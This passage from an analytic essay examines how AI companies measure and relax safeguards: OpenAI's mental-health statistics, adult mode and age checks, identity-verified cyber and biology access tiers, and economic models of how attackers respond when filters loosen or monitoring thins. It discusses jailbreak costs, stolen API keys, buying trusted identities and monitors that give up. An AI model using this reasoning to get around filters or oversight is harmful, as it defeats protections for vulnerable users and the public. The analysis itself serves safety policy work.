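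Users had asked for some of this. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, so many people protested that the company brought it back. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and that some users said they had lost friendships and romantic relationships with the chatbot. These complaints are harder to interpret than a biologist's complaint about a blocked question, because some of the people most attached to a chatbot, who have the most reason to object when it becomes less warm, are also the people the company was worried about.

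### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three types of problem in a given week, and how much better the model has responded to them since an October 3 update. The company wrote detailed guides to how each problem appears in conversation and how the model should reply, and outside experts reviewed the guides. It then searched real traffic for matching conversations, and also tested the model on difficult conversations, some graded by software and some by psychiatrists and psychologists.

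In the table, a poor response is one that doesn't fully follow OpenAI's guides. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons are with an earlier version of GPT-5.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
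| Fall in poor responses to hard cases, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good responses to hard cases, graded by software | From 27% to 92% | From 77% to 91% | From 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. By the same arithmetic, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Some people are in more than one category, so adding the columns would count them more than once.

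OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these shares a great deal, because the signs are so rare. In general,

share flagged = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the true share of users with signs of a problem, *c* is the share of those users whom the system catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Suppose the system catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one other user in 2,000. If it flags 0.07% of users, the true share is about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If it catches only half the real cases but wrongly flags just one user in 10,000, the true share is about 0.12%, or 960,000 people. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but its post gives neither rate.

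The fall in poor responses is less sensitive to false alarms. If half the flagged conversations came from people who were fine, and both versions of the model answered those people well, the number of poor responses would still drop by 65%. Missed conversations are a bigger problem because a detector and a chatbot may overlook the same indirect hints of distress. The detector may therefore miss the conversations in which the model still responds badly.

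A percentage fall also doesn't show how many poor responses remain, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. If 5% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning used to get a poor response in a given week, 1.75% would still get one after a 65% fall, which is 21,000 people a week.

The software-graded scores are the most impressive but probably the least informative, because OpenAI built its new tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any new model would improve on such a test, just as students picked for one bad exam result tend to do better on the next. The clinicians found smaller gains, although they compared the update with a different model. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable.

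### When ordinary traffic is good evidence

Ordinary traffic is good evidence about a safeguard if the people at risk don't adapt to the safeguard, the harm is common enough to measure, and the company can detect it.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. People who confide in a chatbot like this want someone to talk to, so, unlike people attempting misuse, they would probably write much the same things whichever safeguards OpenAI was running. This month's traffic is therefore a reasonable guide to next month's, even if the safeguards change a little. It may also be the only record that these people are in danger.

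Enough ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning for OpenAI to test a change directly. If it loosened one restriction for a random 1% of users, that group would include about 12,000 such people each week. If the change doubled the rate of poor responses from 1% to 2%, about 240 of them would get a poor response instead of 120. That difference is far too large to be chance, so OpenAI would know within a week to reverse the change. The same trial of a biological weapons filter might run for years without a single case. Since the ChatGPT trial would give about 120 more people a poor response in that week, OpenAI should try the change on simulated conversations first.

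OpenAI's ability to detect the harm is less certain. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched that August. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, parents often got an alert late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI may have detected these conversations and decided they weren't serious enough for an alert, but the result is still a reason to want published error rates. OpenAI has released better figures for another detector, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early testing it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The classifier therefore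 became more accurate and not just more lenient.

Even a perfect detector would cover only what people and the model wrote, so it could not show whether a user who stopped writing had recovered or was in serious trouble.

The October figures were therefore fairly good evidence that the updated model responded better to people in distress. They were much weaker evidence for relaxing the restrictions, because OpenAI collected them while the restrictions were in force. Even if nobody tried to evade a safeguard, a warmer personality could lead more people to become attached to the chatbot, and erotic conversations could have a stronger effect. The 0.15% of users who showed signs of emotional reliance were reacting to that month's ChatGPT, and the share could change with a different version. Attachment may also take months to develop, so a short trial could miss it.

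### Teenagers and persistent users

The plan for adult content depended on keeping out teenagers, some of whom would try to get access. OpenAI's main tool for this is age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. The company told Nolan that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience if it couldn't confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults would have ways to prove theirs.

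The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them could have reached the adult version. OpenAI could lower the number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but then it would treat more adults as teenagers. Some adults were already complaining about this in early 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

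The 12% error rate is weak evidence of how well the system would handle teenagers who set out to fool it. Before the launch of adult content, a 15-year-old had less reason to write like an adult or borrow an older sibling's account. Afterward, some would try these tricks and tell their friends what worked. An error rate from before the launch would then be too low, for the same reason that Lucas's economic data stopped being reliable once the policy changed.

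Adults also adapt when they want something the chatbot won't provide. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, describes an early example in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. A customer had built a role-playing game on OpenAI's model, and one analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were sexually explicit. Sometimes the players steered the story that way, and sometimes the model did. OpenAI responded by banning erotic uses of its models.

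Someone in crisis who asks for comfort has no reason to disguise the request, but someone who asks for a means of self-harm and gets a refusal may ask again in another way. OpenAI tests for this with long conversations that it chose because they were likely to make the model fail, and it estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. For requests about self-harm methods, tests in which the user keeps trying are better evidence than average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes benchmarks for resistance to jailbreaks.

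The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, is suing OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied in court that it was not responsible, that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken terms that prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. Whatever its legal merits, the last point has little bearing on how well the safeguards work. A rule may deter people who are afraid of losing their accounts, but it is unlikely to stop someone in that much distress.

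### The demand for proof

Adler was the most prominent critic of the relaxation. He wrote in the New York Times that OpenAI should "show its work" if it had good reason to think it could bring back erotica, and summed up his demand as "Prove it" (Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*). He called the October statistics a "great first step" but objected that they included no comparison with earlier months. He wanted regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety.

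Nobody can prove that relaxing a safeguard is safe, as Herley pointed out about computer security. But the reports Adler asked for are possible, because this harm is common enough to count. OpenAI had published a comparison of the quality of the model's responses over time, but had reported how many users were in trouble for only one point in time. If emotional reliance rose after OpenAI changed the chatbot's personality, outsiders could not tell without figures from before the change. So Adler had good reason to want the reports to begin before OpenAI relaxed the restrictions.

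Others doubted the age checks. Nolan reports that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban expected the plan to "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the checks. Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs".

Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that the company was not retreating from its mental-health protections. For teenagers, it would still put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. His argument about freedom is reasonable and doesn't depend on how many users are in distress. But he had also claimed that OpenAI could relax the restrictions safely, and to support that claim he needed evidence about the relaxed version.

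### What became of the plan

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December 2025 as planned. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, reports that Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo that month and told teams to focus on the core product until the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed the mode again, this time without a new date, saying it had higher priorities, including improving ChatGPT's personality.

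In late March OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which engineers found hard to filter out. Some investors saw a large risk to the company's reputation for little revenue. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and one adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

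OpenAI found these problems before the launch, through tests and expert judgment rather than traffic, whereas xAI had restricted Grok's image editing only after millions of sexualized pictures were public. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided anything. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), one reason was a lack of hard data on those effects. OpenAI thus came close to conceding Adler's point, since it had also lacked that data when Altman announced the plan in October.

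OpenAI had not launched the mode by December 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted in September that the mode had no release date and that the existing limits still applied to users who asked for erotica. OpenAI has not published a before-and-after account of its other mental-health restrictions for adults, so it is harder to tell how far the company relaxed them.

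OpenAI tightened the restrictions for teenagers. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), the technology writer Mike Elgan complained that the company knew how to make its chatbot less harmful but chose not to do so for adults. Common Sense Media still judged the teen version an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

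In its first report on teen use, also from October, OpenAI put the average at under 15 minutes a day. A small number of teenagers could still be spending hours a day with the chatbot, and they are the ones most likely to be in trouble. The same month, eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. On October 30, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and said it would end conversations with users of any age who seemed fixated on violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. If the reports include mental health, outsiders will be able to follow the trend that Adler asked to see.

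## Looser safeguards for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic loosen some safeguards for security professionals and biologists who verify their identity, and keep them for everyone else. If the checks work, honest researchers are wrongly blocked less often, without helping anonymous attackers. OpenAI also adjusts safeguards by age, giving teenagers a stricter ChatGPT than it gives adults.

### OpenAI's programs

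OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, SecurityBrief reported. An organization's applicant shows a government ID and gives basic details of the business and its planned work. Under the terms on OpenAI's application form, only the organization's own staff may use the access, and only for authorized defensive work. The organization must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that anyone else has gained access. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion, without a refund. It concedes that these measures can't prevent all misuse.

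In August OpenAI added two access tiers to Daybreak, the wider security project that includes Trusted Access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen security requests, though the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares both with the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version completed 1.5% of these requests, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

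Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's own refusals stopped nearly all of them. A clean misuse record on Blue would therefore be weak evidence about Red, where OpenAI has loosened the refusals too. The test covers the riskiest kind of security work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defense.

GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life sciences research. It launched in April 2026 for selected customers, including Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier work and requires a further review. OpenAI applies stricter monitoring to Discovery, whose users have gone through less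 review.

OpenAI also has a program for biologists who use its regular models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organizations to report any suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. The terms also cover controls against insider threats, including a named person who oversees use of the program.

### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers in 2025. It vetted them by hand, looking at whether each user's organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security.

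Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, up from one when the program began in April 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and is only for organizations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and allows 25 users. All tiers prohibit some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

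According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, an access program for scientists was one of the company's highest priorities in August. Anthropic then introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals safeguards it calls "more permissive for biology-related work". In September, IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only.

The table compares the programs. Anthropic's short description of its life sciences program leaves out most of the terms, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-Rosalind doesn't explain how the company withdraws access.

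| | Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals and organizations doing authorized security work | Organizations with business agreements; labs at US universities | Organizations; individuals for Defense Access only | Life science professionals, by invitation |
| Checks | Government ID, business details, planned use | Organization, research and planned use | Government ID, business registration, type of work; proof of expertise for higher tiers | Vetting, details not stated |
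| Safeguards lifted | Blue: filters on security requests. Red: many refusals as well | Depends on the tier | Some cyber safeguards, depending on the tier | Some biology safeguards |
| Safeguards kept | Blue: the model's own refusals. Both: rules against cyber abuse | Biological safeguards set for each tier | Bans on the worst cyber activity; all biology safeguards | Not stated |
| Logging | OpenAI monitors use | OpenAI monitors use, more strictly in Discovery | Anthropic retains data and people review automated flags, with some exemptions | Not stated |
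| Withdrawal | At OpenAI's discretion, without refund | Not stated | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time | Not stated |

### What verified traffic is evidence of

Verification probably lowers two terms in the earlier formula, the number of would-be misusers and the share of them who try. The checks turn some would-be misusers away and discourage others from applying. Those who get in know that the company has their name and may be reading their requests, so they have more to lose than someone with a throwaway account.

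Suppose 100,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them want to misuse it. The company approves 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the would-be misusers, so it admits 79,920 honest people and 5 misusers, or about 63 misusers per million approved users. If it then gave the same settings to all 100,000 applicants and expected the same rate of misuse, it would plan for about 6 misusers and get 100. This example also leaves out people who would never have applied because they didn't want to show a passport.

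The five who got in are also likely to be more capable than the rest, since they had the skill or money to pass the checks. They may also be hard to spot, because a penetration tester has a professional reason to ask for a working exploit, just as the red-teamers among Anthropic's contractors had a reason to ask about pathogens.

Verified traffic is much better evidence about usefulness, because it can show which blocked requests professionals needed and how a model behaves on real work without the filters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watch how a small group used its Astra model, and to expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident of "the right calibration". Watching a small group is a sensible way to decide whether to admit more defenders who will pass the same checks, but it would be a poor basis for giving the public the same settings.

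### Getting hold of a trusted identity

An attacker who wants help that a filter blocks can either beat the filter or get an account that doesn't have it. A sensible attacker picks whichever is cheaper:

attacker's cost = the lower of (cost of a jailbreak, cost of a trusted identity)

Finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with publicly documented techniques costs more than $14,200, according to the AI Security Leaderboard. If a criminal could buy a suitable verified account for $2,000, making the filter ten times harder to beat would add nothing to the criminal's costs. To find this weakness, the company would have to hire people to apply with false papers and try to trick customers out of their passwords, because red-teaming the filter wouldn't reveal it.

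The risk grows with the number of accounts, just as an attacker's odds grow with repeated attempts. If each of 5,000 accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be. If the chance for each account is only 0.01%, there is still about a 39% chance. So admitting more people adds risk even if they are all honest, and the company needs to be able to notice a stolen account and shut it down quickly.

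Several of the programs' rules make sense as defenses against theft. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and has set December 15, 2026 as the date to end long-lived keys in that tier. A week still gives a thief plenty of time. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's misuse report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1 to protect against stolen passwords. These keys work only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. Anthropic also pays outside vendors to look for leaked credentials on black markets.

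To catch false credentials, Anthropic asks for the physical ID document and may ask for a live selfie. It wants proof of expertise that it can confirm independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Those requirements would stop a hurried criminal, but an intelligence service could set up a real company and wait. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to hand it over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

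An honest organization can employ someone who misuses its access, or it can resell that access. Anthropic requires background checks for the higher tiers, and neither company lets members share their access with outsiders without permission. These rules address a real problem. Contractors used a stolen API key to reach Mythos Preview, and the platform in the chikungunya case gave scientists covert access to Claude.

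OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages about their programs report no misuse by verified users. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the pages are meant to explain how to join, and Anthropic's three tiers are only a few months old.

Neither company can use measurements of the model to decide how strict its vetting should be. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. OpenAI could therefore delay Astra under the framework and release GPT-5.6-Cyber to verified users three days later.

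### Objections to verification

The programs exist partly because defenders complained. Many were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). However, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block approved users doing permitted work.

Most of the other complaints appear in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry post by a product engineer. Claude found a flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards then stopped the work. After reading the requirements for verification, the engineer objected to the wait, the request for a passport or ID, the data retention and the possibility of being turned down anyway. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

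The post argues that criminals don't apply for approval because they can use models without safeguards. This argument holds when GLM 5.3 can handle the flaw, since blocking Claude then slows the defender without hindering the attacker. A jailbreak that unlocked the same help would be a CJS-0 on Anthropic's own severity scale. The argument doesn't work for abilities that only the newest models have, which are the main reason for vetting users.

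The wait for approval depends on the tier. In October Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. It has since cut the target for Defense Access to two days. The independent researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, but Anthropic says high demand is slowing reviews. Two weeks is a serious delay for a team dealing with a break-in, though Anthropic gives applicants the lower tier in the meantime if they qualify.

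Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them and shares them only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires. This answers the worry about training that TechRadar reported in April. It answers the engineer's worry about leaks less fully, because Persona's records could also be stolen.

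Data retention is harder to resolve because many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their source code, but Anthropic says it needs the data to detect misuse. In April, according to its *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic excluded customers with zero data retention from the program. By July it was suggesting that they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. It now lets organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos join without retention until its customer-controlled storage is ready. Each exemption makes misuse harder to detect. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which proposes similar checks for biologists, argues that monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse and that verified identities are needed to show who was responsible.

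Small and foreign defenders have the strongest complaint. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities. But OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its program for protecting critical software, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

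OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These subsidies help defenders who can't afford the models, but a skilled tester who works alone and has no registered company would still be limited to Defense Access.

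## How attackers respond when a defense is weakened

Identity checks make it harder to get an account with looser safeguards, and filters make it harder to get a harmful answer. Both work partly by making misuse more trouble than it is worth. Economists have a simple way to describe how people weigh that trade-off, which helps explain why weak limits on Grok attracted many people who wanted to misuse it, while a missing filter on Anthropic's contractors seems to have attracted nobody.

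### An attacker's costs and gains

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offense if they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, people may turn to crime because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their motives don't. How many offenses they commit then depends on their chance of conviction, the punishment, and other factors such as what they could earn legally.

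Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft used similar reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm despite weak passwords and out-of-date software. Their 2011 paper *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that a mass attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it targets, including the people it fails against. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, a script can find the dog's name online for 1%, and it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker who tries a million customers then gets into one account. The people with weak passwords are safe because too few others share their weakness to make the attack profitable, so the low rate of theft is hardly evidence that their passwords are good.

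An attacker who wants one harmful answer from an AI model can keep trying until a request gets through. If each try costs *c* and has an independent chance *p* of success, it takes 1/*p* tries on average, so

expected cost of a success = *c* / *p*

and the attack is worthwhile if the gain is larger than that. The costs include the attacker's time, accounts and computing. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out in a form the bank can't reverse. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

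AI can make attacks easier or less expensive to attempt even if a company's defenses stay the same. In Anthropic's misuse report, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. In another case, a criminal used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks, so someone else paid for the attempts.

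### Ten times the misuse from the same number of attempts

Suppose that the number of people who would gain more than *T* dollars from misusing a model is 100,000/*T*, so 100 people would gain more than $1,000 and 10 would gain more than $10,000. Each try costs $20, and each attacker wants one success and keeps trying until they get it. The company then loosens its filter, which raises the chance that a try succeeds from 1% to 10%.

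| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a try succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of a success | $2,000 | $200 |
| People who gain more than that, and attack | 50 | 500 |
| Average tries per attacker | 100 | 10 |
| Total tries | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Blocked tries | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Successes | 50 | 500 |

Misuse has risen tenfold, but the number of attempts hasn't changed. A company that counted blocked requests would see them fall by 9% and might conclude that fewer people were attacking. Counting attackers would reveal the change, but this is difficult when one attacker can run thousands of accounts, as Alibaba did.

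All the extra successes come from new people, because the original 50 would have succeeded anyway and the looser filter only saves them time and money. An analyst who assumed that only those 50 people would attack would therefore forecast no extra misuse. In practice, some of the 50 would probably also attack again, since each success would take much less time and money.

The example depends heavily on how many people stand to gain how much. A more general version is

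attackers = *A* × (*p* / *c*)^*α*

attempts = attackers / *p*

where *A* sets the overall number of people and *α* sets how quickly that number falls as the gain rises. The example above has *α* = 1, which is the only value that leaves attempts exactly unchanged. The next table keeps the strict filter at 50 attackers and 5,000 attempts, and varies the distribution.

| Distribution of gains | Attackers with the looser filter | Attempts with the looser filter |
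|---|---|---|
| 50 people gain over $2,000, and nobody else gains over $200 | 50 | 500 |
| *α* = 0.5 (many of the possible attackers gain a lot) | 158 | 1,580 |
| *α* = 1 | 500 | 5,000 |
| *α* = 2 (most of the possible attackers gain little) | 5,000 | 50,000 |

In the first row, loosening the filter is safe because everyone the filter might deter has already decided to attack. In the last row, misuse rises a hundredfold. Attempts increase only if *α* is above 1, so a jump in attempts is a good warning, but a flat or falling count doesn't show that the looser filter is safe.

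Nobody seems to have measured this distribution for any kind of AI misuse. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacks that require effort for each victim are profitable only if a few victims are worth a great deal and most are worth little. If attackers' gains are just as uneven, a rule like 100,000/*T* is a reasonable starting point for fraud and theft. Far more people would probably gain a little from pranks and harassment, which would make *α* larger. A dollar figure makes little sense for biological weapons, and the few people who want such a weapon may pay almost anything for it.

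### What the formula leaves out

Attackers don't know *p*, so they decide based on what they believe it is. Their belief can lag well behind the true value, as it probably did for Anthropic's contractors, though publicity shortens the lag.

There is some evidence from computer security about how much publicity speeds things up. Ransbotham and Mitra, in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied more than 400 million security alerts from over 900 firms in 2006 and 2007. They compared software flaws that someone had disclosed on a public forum with flaws reported in other ways. Attacks on the publicly disclosed flaws spread about 12 days sooner, and the risk of a first attack on a given firm was higher by 49.7%. (That number looks like the raw coefficient from their statistical model, in which case the increase was really about 64%.)

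Attacks on the publicly disclosed flaws also reached slightly more firms, yet the volume of attempts was about 3.6% lower. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers quickly probed many firms and moved on when they found a countermeasure. Counting attempts would again have been misleading, although the effect was small. The comparison with AI safeguards is imperfect, because public disclosure of a flaw alerts defenders as well as attackers, whereas announcing a looser filter alerts attackers without prompting anyone to add a new defense.

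Attackers also share what they find. Someone who spends $2,000 finding a jailbreak can post it online, and then everyone else needs only one $20 try. In the example, that would make an attack worthwhile for 5,000 people until the company fixed the weakness. The strict filter wouldn't prevent this, but it would make the first discovery slower and more expensive. Sharing does have a drawback for attackers. Herley points out that an attack that reaches millions of people is hard for defenders to miss.

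If 100 thieves break into the same bank account, they have to split whatever is in it, so Florêncio and Herley expect easy targets to be less profitable than they look. This limit does not apply to sexualized images or instructions for weapons, because one person getting them doesn't leave less for anyone else.

Bans raise the cost of failure. If each failed try has a chance *b* of getting the attacker banned, and a new account costs *K*, then

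expected cost of a success = (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *K*) / *p*

With a 5% chance of a ban and $200 for a new account, the expected cost in the example rises from $2,000 to $2,990 under the strict filter and from $200 to $290 under the looser one. The number of attackers falls by about a third in both cases, to 33 under the strict filter and 345 under the looser one. But if the monitor relied on the filter to flag suspicious requests, loosening the filter could also end most of the bans. The number of attackers would then rise about fifteenfold, from 33 to 500.

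The likelihood of a ban may deter users more than its severity. Becker notes that people with judicial experience widely believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. X threatened permanent suspension when Grok users were already watching other people make illegal images in public, apparently without consequences, so it isn't surprising that the threat had so little effect.

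The formula treats the number of people who consider an attack as fixed, but imitation changes it. Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, motives that were probably common among Grok's users. Even so, the formula roughly explains why so many people joined in. When an attempt takes a few seconds and nearly always works, *c*/*p* is close to zero, so mild amusement is enough of a gain.

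### Watching less because there is little to find

So far the company has loosened its filter once and made no further changes. In the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement, both sides keep responding to each other. Citizens decide whether to break the law, and inspectors decide whether to check. Checking takes effort, and inspectors are rewarded only if they catch someone. Citizens gain from breaking the law if nobody checks, but if someone does, the penalty outweighs the gain.

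Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If inspectors always checked, nobody would offend and the checks would be a waste. If they never checked, everyone would offend. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the rates at which neither side gains by changing:

share who offend = cost of an inspection / reward for catching an offender

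share of inspections carried out = gain from the offense / penalty

Suppose that reviewing an account costs an AI company $10, catching a misuser is worth $10,000 to it, misuse gains the user $200, and a ban costs the user $1,000. Misuse then settles at one user in 1,000, and the company reviews 20% of accounts. If misuse falls below that rate, reviews cost the company more than they are worth, so it reviews fewer accounts. Misuse then becomes profitable and rises again.

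The outcome is worse when an inspector can check and still miss the offense, a case that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes. In the example, if a review catches a misuser only half the time, misuse has to reach two users in 1,000 before reviews are worth their cost, and the company has to review 40% of accounts to keep misuse at that level.

The model also implies, oddly, that doubling the penalty doesn't reduce offenses, because inspectors respond by checking half as often. Economists have argued about this for years. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it in laboratory experiments and concluded that punishment does deter, because people don't think as many steps ahead as the theory assumes. The exact equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast, though it is easy to believe that inspectors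 tend to stop checking when checks find nothing.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. In smaller ones, one of the strategies eventually disappears by chance, and high penalties make it more likely to be crime. But when inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and a population that starts with little crime ends up entirely criminal. This happens because the few inspectors find too little crime to justify their work and give up before crime grows.

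An AI company with a small team monitoring hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position, except that it can hire reviewers again. In the simulation, inspectors can't come back once they disappear, because none are left for others to copy. The simulated outcome is therefore much too pessimistic as a forecast, but it's a good reason not to judge a monitoring team by how much misuse it finds.

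The political scientist George Tsebelis used the inspection game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who responds to you as part of nature. A company makes this mistake when it forecasts next year's attacks from last year's. Lucas criticized a similar mistake in economics.

### Would attackers just use an open-weight model?

The engineer who objected to Anthropic's identity checks argued that criminals can just use models without safeguards, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download. The argument is sound if the open model is good enough and cheap enough. Becker's framework allows for it, since a person's willingness to commit one offense depends on the risks and rewards of other offenses. Florêncio and Herley give an example from banking. Researchers found a clever way to use a stolen European payment card without its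 PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it because European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN, so the rarity of the attack did not show that the PIN system was secure.

In the earlier example, suppose that an attacker could get the same result from an open model at a fixed total cost.

| Cost with an open model | Successes with the strict filter | Successes with the looser filter | Added by loosening |
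|---|---|---|---|
| Open models can't do it | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| $500 | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

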